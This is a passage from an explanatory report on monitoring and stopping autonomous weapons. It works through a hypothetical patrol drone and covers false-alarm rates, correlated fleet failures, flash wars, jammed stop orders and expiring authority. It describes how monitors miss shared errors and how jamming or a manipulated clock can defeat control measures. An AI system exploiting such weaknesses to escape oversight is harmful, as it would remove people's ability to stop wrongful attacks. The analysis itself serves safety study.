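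This monitor greatly reduced the share of people missed in ordinary images but had little effect on unusual ones. In ordinary images, the detector found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. The monitor wrongly rejected about 5% of the safe images. In unusual images, the share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for both kinds of image, which contradicts the 34.2% in its results.

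A similar monitor for the patrol drone would need thousands of infrared images in which the drone's detector had missed people. Annotators could label only the people they knew about, so they would probably miss a family under a roof.

### Comparing independent estimates

Darren Cofer, an engineer at the aerospace company Collins, worked on monitors for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which combined mathematical proof during design with monitoring during operation. He was concerned with unintended behaviour, meaning anything a system does beyond its requirements. Aviation engineers normally look for it by checking that tests exercise every part of a program and by tracing each part to a requirement. Cofer (2023) explained in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that these checks fail for neural networks because a few tests can exercise all of a network's code, and no individual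 line or connection corresponds to a requirement.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, described a demonstration with an aircraft that steered itself along a runway. A network estimated the position of the centre line from camera images. To make it fail, the engineers trained it only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line by other means:

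- one used satellite navigation
- one used conventional software that detects lines in an image
- one calculated movement from acceleration.

The system used whichever monitor had the highest confidence. If that monitor predicted that the aircraft would leave the safe area, the system slowed or stopped it. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate. The monitors kept the aircraft safe in the runs Cofer presented, but he did not report how often they missed a problem or intervened unnecessarily.

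Later work applied the same approach to avoiding collisions in flight, including with a network engineers had deliberately made defective. Cofer's team also analysed a collision-avoidance network mathematically and found that, in one situation, it did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance. Both projects protected physical quantities, namely the distance from a line and the distance between aircraft. Cofer considered perception the hardest use of neural networks to verify, because the networks are large and it is hard to specify what they should do.

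### Checking whether actions have the expected effects

A monitor can predict the result of each action and compare it with what happens. If ice on the rotors weakened the patrol drone's braking, for example, the drone would slow down less than predicted.

This method can catch problems that unfamiliar-input monitors miss. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, a paper on situations that never appeared in development or testing, focuses on cases in which the system responds differently although its data look normal. For example, the iced drone's speed and motor power might each be within their usual ranges even though the relationship between them has changed. The researchers created eight sets of test data for this problem, and argue that existing methods are poorly suited to it because those methods look for unusual data.

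Checking expected effects works best when an action is small and reversible. The drone can brake gently and measure the result, but it cannot bomb a vehicle as a small, reversible test of who is inside. It could fly lower and watch whether people shoot or scatter, as soldiers would be expected to, but the villagers might scatter too.

### Inspecting the system's reasoning

A monitor could also examine why a system chose an action. In the example of the vehicle that hits a tree, Tate wanted testers to have a record of the system's reasoning. A monitor could read the same record while the vehicle is moving. The table shows what that record might contain and whether a monitor could prevent the crash.

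| Reason for hitting the tree | What the record would show | Could a monitor that reads the record help? |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle did not see the tree | Empty ground | No, because the record contains no tree |
| It saw the tree but did not recognise it | An object with the wrong label, such as "tall grass" | Only if another source suggested a different label |
| It did not know that trees are impassable | A tree on ground marked as passable | Yes, with a rule that trees are obstacles |
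| It planned a bad path | A solid tree and a path that runs into it | Yes, by comparing the path with the map |
| It hit the tree to avoid something worse | A tree, a pedestrian and a choice between them | It should let the vehicle continue |

Inspecting the record is therefore most useful for errors in reasoning and planning, and much less useful for errors in perception. It could also prevent a harmful intervention, such as a monitor whose only rule was "do not hit trees" steering the vehicle into the pedestrian.

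The patrol drone's attack on the excavator resembles the second reason. The record would list the excavator as a military vehicle inside the square, along with a sensible plan to attack it. A monitor could detect the mistake only if it had a better description of military vehicles than the drone did.

The villagers' carrier is a different kind of problem, because the drone's record of it could be accurate in every detail and still not show who is inside. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish an incorrect world model, which contradicts the facts, from an incomplete one, which may be entirely true but lacks information needed for a good decision. Their example is a self-driving car that has data on how well its wheels are gripping the road but not on the temperature, and so brakes badly on ice. They say that adding missing information may require new sensors or communications as well as better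 software.

Engineers also have to make the record readable. Sparrow and colleagues warn that a machine's world model is usually nothing like a person's, so it may be hard to translate into terms that testers can compare with reality. The internal activity of a neural network is even harder to interpret, and Dario and colleagues consider rules about individual neurons uninformative for safety. Their monitor learns the range of internal values that accompanies correct answers and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside it. If the training labels had counted excavators as military vehicles, the values for excavators would fall inside the normal range and the monitor would raise no alarm.

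### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the patrol drones make 10,000 decisions to attack, and 10 are wrong. A monitor catches 90% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly flags 2% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| All decisions | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

Of the 209 alarms, 9 are real, or about one in 23. Most are false because there are 999 correct decisions for every wrong one. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about 0.09% of correct decisions.

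Showing that a monitor is that accurate takes a great deal of testing. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor for automated driving, which detected 29 of 31 failures that the driving system itself gave no sign of and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. Those 100 scenarios were only enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate was no higher than 3.6%. A rate of 3.6% would mean about 360 false alarms in 10,000 decisions. For the radar monitor that caught 56% of errors and flagged 29% of correct answers, only about one alarm in 500 would be real if those rates held.

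Operators may stop responding to a monitor that raises many false alarms, as pilots did with early ground-collision warnings, and designers may suppress its alarms, as Tesla did with radar signals from stationary objects. Sparrow and colleagues cite reports that Uber put comfort ahead of caution in its self-driving cars. They recommend choosing rates of false alarms and missed dangers that leave people a job they can do reliably.

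Checking each of the 209 alarms for 40 seconds would take about 2.3 hours, which is manageable. The greater danger is that after twenty false alarms in a row, the operator may approve the next attack out of habit, without looking closely. If the operator did this for two thirds of the alarms, they would stop at most three of the nine wrongful attacks that the monitor had flagged.

Alternatively, the drone could hold fire automatically after every alarm. Among the attacks that went ahead, the share of wrong ones would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 9,791, but the drone would also cancel 200 correct attacks, or 2% of them. If *H* is the harm from a wrongful attack and *C* is the harm from cancelling a correct one, the monitor is worth using when 9*H* > 200*C*, which means a wrongful attack must be more than about 22 times as bad as a missed opportunity. That trade-off seems reasonable for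 a patrol drone, which can often find the same vehicle again later.

For a warship under missile attack, holding fire after every alarm could lose far more lives than it saves. If each missile that got through killed 30 sailors and each wrongful shot killed 290 airline passengers, then at the same error rates, holding fire would save 2,610 passengers, but 6,000 sailors would die.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the main system is wrong. If 100 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong instead of 10, there would be 90 real alarms and 198 false ones, so nearly a third would be real. The same monitor would therefore be more useful in a valley full of refugees, where the main system is likely to make more mistakes, than over an empty desert.

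An enemy could exploit automatic restraint by painting odd patterns on its vehicles to make them look unfamiliar. Ordinary changes in a war could also make targets look unfamiliar. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar systems that identify targets, lists new types of target, unseen imaging conditions and jamming among the problems such systems must handle. Each could push the false-alarm rate well above 2%.

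### When the monitor makes the same mistake

The calculation applies the 90% catch rate to all wrong decisions, whatever their cause. If six of the ten come from a cause that also misleads the monitor, such as the faulty target library, the monitor misses those six and catches 90% of the other four, which is 3.6 on average. In general, if a share β of the errors has such a cause and the monitor catches 90% of the rest, it catches 0.9(1 − β) of the total.

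Shared training data is one reason a monitor and the network it watches can fail together. Cai and Koutsoukos trained their monitor on the same 8,160 images as the network. This makes sense for detecting images unlike those the network was trained on, but the monitor would treat a mislabelled excavator in the training data as familiar. Zimmermann and colleagues reduced this problem by using a separately trained vision network, but both networks receive the same image, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might design an image that fools both.

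Two monitors with different sensors could produce fewer false alarms than one. Suppose each caught 90% of wrong decisions and flagged 2% of correct ones, their errors were independent, and the drone was set to hold fire only when both raised an alarm. Together they would catch about 8 of the 10 wrong decisions and flag only 4 correct ones. Two thirds of the alarms would then be real, which would give an operator good reason to take them seriously.

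Using different sensors can work very well for physical measurements. Satellite navigation and acceleration sensors rely on different physics, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both directly. But Cofer's three monitors were not fully independent, so an error in one could spread to another. The system used the vision monitor's estimate to correct the satellite position, and it started the acceleration monitor from the best estimate of the other two.

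For the patrol drone, radar could expose a decoy that had the right temperature but the wrong shape, and it could help in fog, which degrades infrared images. But Sparrow and colleagues note that even high-resolution imaging radar may be unable to distinguish a stationary target from some background objects. Radar also would not correct the faulty target library, so it would only confirm that the excavator fits the library's description.

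More sensors of this kind would not help the villagers either. Infrared, radar and sound could all correctly identify the vehicle as an enemy carrier, and their agreement would raise the drone's confidence in a wrongful attack. The drone would still have no information that villagers have taken the vehicle. People nearby may know this, but the military would need a way to get their reports to the drone or its operator, and someone would have to match a report of an abandoned carrier to the vehicle on the drone's camera.

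## Whether a warning comes early enough to act

Suppose a friendly unit reports by radio that villagers have taken the carrier. The report saves them only if a stop order takes effect before the bomb leaves the drone. Before then, a person or system has to detect the problem, decide to stop the attack and transmit the order, and the drone has to carry it out.

Documented times for these stages range from a tenth of a second to more than two hours. The table draws on cases collected by Scharre and on simulations by Borghoff and colleagues of drones and a ground vehicle. Its usual range of delays for satellite control comes from Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*.

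| Stage | What happened | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A safety board with a 5-second limit noticed that its sensors had stopped | 5 s | Borghoff and colleagues |
| Detecting | Operators at Three Mile Island found a closed cooling valve | 8 min | Scharre |
| Detecting | Apollo 13's crew and ground control found the source of odd readings | 17 min | Scharre |
| Detecting | Operators at Three Mile Island found a valve stuck open | 2 h 20 min | Scharre |
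| Deciding | An F-15E crew saw what looked like a church and steered their weapon away | 9 s | Scharre |
| Transmitting | A signal travelled one way by satellite | 0.25–1 s | Thirtyacre |
| Taking effect | A simulated safety gate blocked a command after a sensor reading | 0.1 s | Borghoff and colleagues |

Detection takes longest when people don't understand what has gone wrong. In 1979, a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. Within 13 seconds of the start of the accident, several automatic safety systems had acted and the operators had responded, but two valves were still in the wrong position. A repair tag hid the indicator light for one valve, and the light for the other had failed.

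A reactor is much harder to understand than a video of one vehicle, so these times are a poor guide to how long an operator needs to recognise an excavator. They are a better guide to how long a headquarters might need to work out why several drones have attacked the wrong targets.

Transmission uses little of the patrol drone's 40 seconds. If the video reaches the operator a second late and the stop order takes another second to arrive, the drone flies 60 metres in that time. Delays of this size matter much more when a person has to steer than when, as here, the operator has to send only one order. In Thirtyacre's experiment, 29 fighter pilots flew simulated dogfights with added delay. In the high-speed fights, a total delay of 1.25 seconds lowered their score by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, enough to turn an even fight into a probable defeat.

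How late a warning can come depends on whether the weapon can be steered after release. In 1999, the F-15E crew were guiding a weapon towards a suspected radar in Serbia. The picture became clear 12 seconds before impact, and with three seconds left the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The patrol drone's bomb falls for about ten seconds and cannot be steered, so the same decision would have come about seven seconds after release, too late to prevent the strike.

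### How much harm a delay allows

Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm an autonomous system could do from the start of a failure until a person corrects it. It depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the system attacks, how many munitions it carries, how far it can travel and how long the correction takes.

He compares two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, while the Harpy searches for targets for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake civilian equipment for enemy radars, each could still destroy only one target, but the Harpy would be far more likely to come across civilian equipment. Operators who noticed the fault could stop launching either weapon, but they might be unable to recall Harpies already in the air.

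For a group of systems that share a flaw, a rough estimate of the harm is

*H* ≈ *N* × *r* × *D*

Here *H* is the number of wrongful engagements before a stop, *N* is the number of systems, *r* is the rate of wrongful engagements per system, and *D* is the total delay.

Suppose 50 drones share a flaw that makes each one carry out a wrongful attack every ten minutes. Unlike the patrol drone, each can reload at an automatic station. If the stop takes effect after 12 minutes, between the eight minutes at Three Mile Island and the 17 on Apollo 13, the drones will have carried out 50 × 0.1 × 12 = 60 wrongful attacks.

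The commander could instead release the drones in batches of five and check each batch before launching the next. The same flaw would then cause six wrongful engagements. A third option is to give each drone one munition and no way to reload.

| Arrangement | Stop after 12 minutes | No stop for two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 drones that reload | 60 | 600 |
| First batch of five, with reloading | 6 | 60 |
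| 50 drones with one munition each | At most 50 | At most 50 |
| First batch of five, with one munition each | At most 5 | At most 5 |

With a 12-minute delay, the cap on munitions helps much less than staged release, but the cap has the advantage of working even if nobody notices the flaw.

Staged release may prevent somewhat less harm than the table shows, because a small batch produces evidence more slowly. Suppose headquarters reacts only after three wrongful attacks and then needs 11.4 minutes to stop the drones. Fifty drones make three such attacks in about 36 seconds, so the total delay is 12 minutes, as before. Five drones take six minutes, which raises the delay to 17.4 minutes and the number of wrongful attacks from six to nearly nine, still far fewer than the 60 made by fifty drones.

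Launching in batches takes longer. If each batch flies for 12 minutes before the next one leaves, the tenth batch leaves 108 minutes after the first. A commander searching for vehicles over a quiet valley can probably accept this delay, but one facing an armoured attack may not.

The rate *r* is hard to estimate in advance because it combines a very small chance of error with a very large number of encounters. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 60 Patriot batteries were in place while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between them. Scharre points out that an error rate of one in 10,000, which might sound safe to a policymaker, could mean hundreds of attacks on friendly aircraft over millions of encounters.

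### Why the whole fleet may fail together

Sparrow and colleagues warned that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time across a whole force. Engineers call this a correlated failure. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computer systems shut down when they crossed the international date line, due to a software fault that testing had not revealed.

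Calculating average harm can hide this danger. Suppose each of 50 drones has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, two or more drones fail on the same day about once in 850 days, and all 50 practically never do. If the drones share one flaw that affects all or none of them, all 50 fail together about once in 1,000 days. The average number of failures per day is 0.05 in both cases, but a military can replace two drones much more easily than it can recover from 50 simultaneous attacks on its own troops.

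Scharre argues that people provide some protection against this because different people often reach different conclusions in the same situation, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. The argument is sound for individual judgement but weaker when everyone has the same training and sees the same display. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their system, and if each of the 50 drones had its own operator, all 50 operators might accept the same wrong label.

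Correlated failure also limits what staged release can achieve. The first five drones reveal a flaw only if they meet the conditions that trigger it. If the flaw depends on a change of date, the first batch could fly all afternoon without a problem before the whole fleet fails at midnight. The first batch should therefore fly in conditions as close as possible to those the others will meet, and some drones should stay on the ground even after that batch succeeds.

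A stop that covers the whole fleet must also remain in force. According to Scharre, after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, the US Army kept its Patriot batteries on standby to prevent automatic engagements. On 2 April 2003, a battery displayed a false missile track, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and an operator took the routine step of bringing it to "ready", which ended the standby. The operator did not know, or had forgotten, that the battery was still in automatic mode. It fired, and its missile hit the US Navy F/A-18.

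### When opposing systems react to each other

The estimate *N* × *r* × *D* assumes a constant rate of wrongful engagements. The rate can grow quickly if each attack provokes another.

Suppose two countries' drones patrol opposite sides of a border, and each side's software fires two munitions for every one fired at it. One drone's software misclassifies an opposing drone's turn as an attack and fires once. If each reply takes ten seconds, the two sides will have fired 127 munitions after a minute but only 15 after 30 seconds, so stopping the exchange at 30 seconds instead of a minute prevents almost nine tenths of the shots. If the software fired only one munition for every one fired at it, the total after a minute would be seven.

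UNIDIR includes such a "flash war" among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. American regulators concluded that an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours, and that high-speed trading programs had then driven prices down further. As Scharre notes, later researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market.

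When the price of a widely traded share-index future fell 12.75 points in half a second, the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. The software reacted faster than any person could have. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, described the pause and urged regulators to require similar ones in other markets.

Opposing armies hide their algorithms from each other, as rival traders do, so nobody can test beforehand how the algorithms will interact. In both cases, an opponent who learns to predict an algorithm can exploit it. But weapons take time to reach their targets and eventually run out, so a flash war would probably unfold over seconds or minutes, not milliseconds.

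An exchange can halt every trader at once, but in war, as Scharre puts it, there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'". A country also has little reason to believe an opponent who denies attacking. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right, and the system's satellites had in fact registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Soviet leaders could have called Washington on a hotline, but they would have learned nothing from a denial, since the United States would also have denied a real attack.

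A military can still limit when its own weapons fire. It could require a person to approve every attack, which Scharre compares to a circuit breaker in a financial market, or let its drones fire three times before an operator has to approve more. The exchange of fire would then end quickly if the other side's software fired only when fired upon. If that software kept attacking, the pause would leave the first side's drones exposed, so each country has a reason to want the other to adopt the limit first.

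Even machines on the same side can interact badly. In an early version of the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, the software kept reissuing a mission against one intruder and assigning it to whichever drone was nearest. As the intruder moved, the software sent both drones after it, and they collided. Each drone had a working safety board, but the board's distance sensor detected objects only straight ahead. The researchers fixed the fault by making the software assign each target only once.

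### When the stop order cannot get through

So far, the stop order has at least reached the drones, but a communications failure could block it. *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) quotes Andrew Metrick, a CNAS analyst, who assumed that in places "our communications are going to break and fail". Drone operators in Ukraine face a "cat-and-mouse game" over jamming, according to *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025).

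If the link fails completely, the delay lasts until the mission ends. For the 50 drones that reload, that could mean 600 wrongful engagements in two hours instead of 60. What happens then depends on how the designers programmed the drones to behave without a link. Scharre describes three options:

- A fail-safe drone attacks only targets that a person approved before the link failed. It may defend itself by jamming or other non-lethal means. This limits the harm from a flaw, but the military may lose the drone and will miss new targets.
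- A fail-dangerous drone attacks only approved targets but may use limited lethal force to defend itself. It has a better chance of surviving, at the risk that it mistakes a harmless approach for an attack.
- A fail-deadly drone may attack new targets that nobody has approved. It remains useful under jamming, and Scharre accepts that this option may sometimes carry less overall risk to friendly forces. It also has the greatest damage potential.

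The patrol drone would be fail-deadly if its orders let it continue attacking without a link. Scharre doubts that militaries need this for most attacks, because a drone that loses its main link may still be able to communicate in other ways. Jam-resistant radios can still send small amounts of data over short distances, so a crew in a nearby vehicle could receive a still picture of the target and approve or refuse the attack.

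Commanders sometimes choose to cut contact with a weapon. UNIDIR points out that radio silence may preserve surprise, which a commander may value more than the ability to watch the weapon and shut it down. Some might also want to cut the link to keep hackers out. Scharre calls this "a strange choice" because hostile software could still enter during maintenance, and nobody could then regain control of a drone in flight.

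### Authority that expires unless someone renews it

Designers can make a drone's permission to attack expire after a fixed period unless the operator regularly renews it. The drone holds fire once its permission expires, so a headquarters that discovers a flaw can stop it by withholding renewals, even if a stop order would not get through.

Choosing how long a permission lasts involves a trade-off. Suppose the operators of the 50 faulty drones send a renewal every ten seconds, and each renewal has an independent chance of being jammed. A drone loses its authority only after missing six renewals in a row if its permission lasts one minute, or 60 in a row if it lasts ten minutes.

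| Length of permission | Wrongful attacks after the last renewal | Time without authority if jamming blocks half the renewals | Time without authority if jamming blocks 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 5 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 10 minutes | About 50 | Practically none | 0.2% |

In practice, jamming and hills tend to block signals for long stretches, so the drones would lose more time than the table shows. A commander might choose ten minutes for drones flying over empty desert, where a wrongful attack is unlikely, and one minute for drones flying over an inhabited valley.

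Critics can object that if the drones' authority expires unless renewed, an enemy can disable the whole force by blocking the renewals for long enough, without shooting down any drones. The enemy may time this to coincide with its own attack. Longer permissions only delay the effect.

This is a strong objection for weapons that protect people. A warship whose air defences shut down when jammed would be easy to sink. But Scharre observes that such weapons are now on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, where the operators have a wired connection and can disable the weapon by hand. They can supervise it without radio, so expiring authority adds little. The difficult cases are unmanned defences at remote sites, which need a fast response and a radio link.

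The objection is weaker for the patrol drone. If its permission expires, it misses some targets but can search again later. It could also lose its authority in steps, losing permission to attack new targets after one minute but keeping limited self-defence for longer, much like Scharre's fail-dangerous option. An enemy would still gain something by jamming the drone, and a military that will not tolerate this must accept that it will not be able to recall some of its armed drones.

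### A simulated test of time limits

The simulation by Borghoff and colleagues also tested what happens when both permission and evidence expire. It used a real autopilot's software, but the sensors, the intruding drone and the 400-metre stretch of coast were simulated. The system could send a drone to intercept only if it had recent matching detections from radar and a radio receiver, recent confirmation from a camera and recent authorisation from a supervisor.

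The system took 12.2 seconds on average to launch a mission after first detecting the intruder, which flew about 73 metres in that time. It spent nearly all of this time waiting for the intruder to come within range of each sensor. Microphones detected the intruder first, and when the researchers switched them off, the measured time fell to 5.4 seconds even though the mission started no earlier. A delay figure therefore means little unless we know when timing began.

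The researchers also delayed the supervisor's authorisation. They did 20 runs at each delay, and missions began in every run at 0, 5 and 10 seconds but in none at 20 seconds. The camera could see the intruder for about 8.5 seconds and each confirmation stayed valid for ten, so the supervisor had roughly 18.5 seconds to authorise a mission. A limit like this would stop the patrol drone's operator from approving an attack based on an old picture, but in the coastal defence runs it meant that a supervisor who took 20 seconds to decide let the intruder through.

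The tests revealed two weaknesses in the time limits. When the software combined several detections, it gave the result a new time stamp, so evidence that was already two seconds old counted as fresh for another ten. The safety boards also relied on a clock that could fail or that an attacker might manipulate. When the clock froze at a plausible time, a board kept accepting the last reading from a dead sensor. When the clock was stuck at zero, the board grounded a healthy vehicle. The researchers recommend a separate, protected timer. A drone whose authority expires would need one too, since a stopped clock could extend its permission indefinitely.

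In the simulation, the safety boards ran on the same computer as the software they were supposed to restrain, so the runs could not show that the boards would survive an attack on that computer. The sensor readings were based on the intruder's actual position in the simulator, and no run tested real radio links under jamming. All the runs used one stretch of coast. There were 20 successes in 20 runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%. The study did not measure how long a person would take to decide. Borghoff and colleagues plan to build a physical safety board and to replace the programmed supervisor with a console for real operators.
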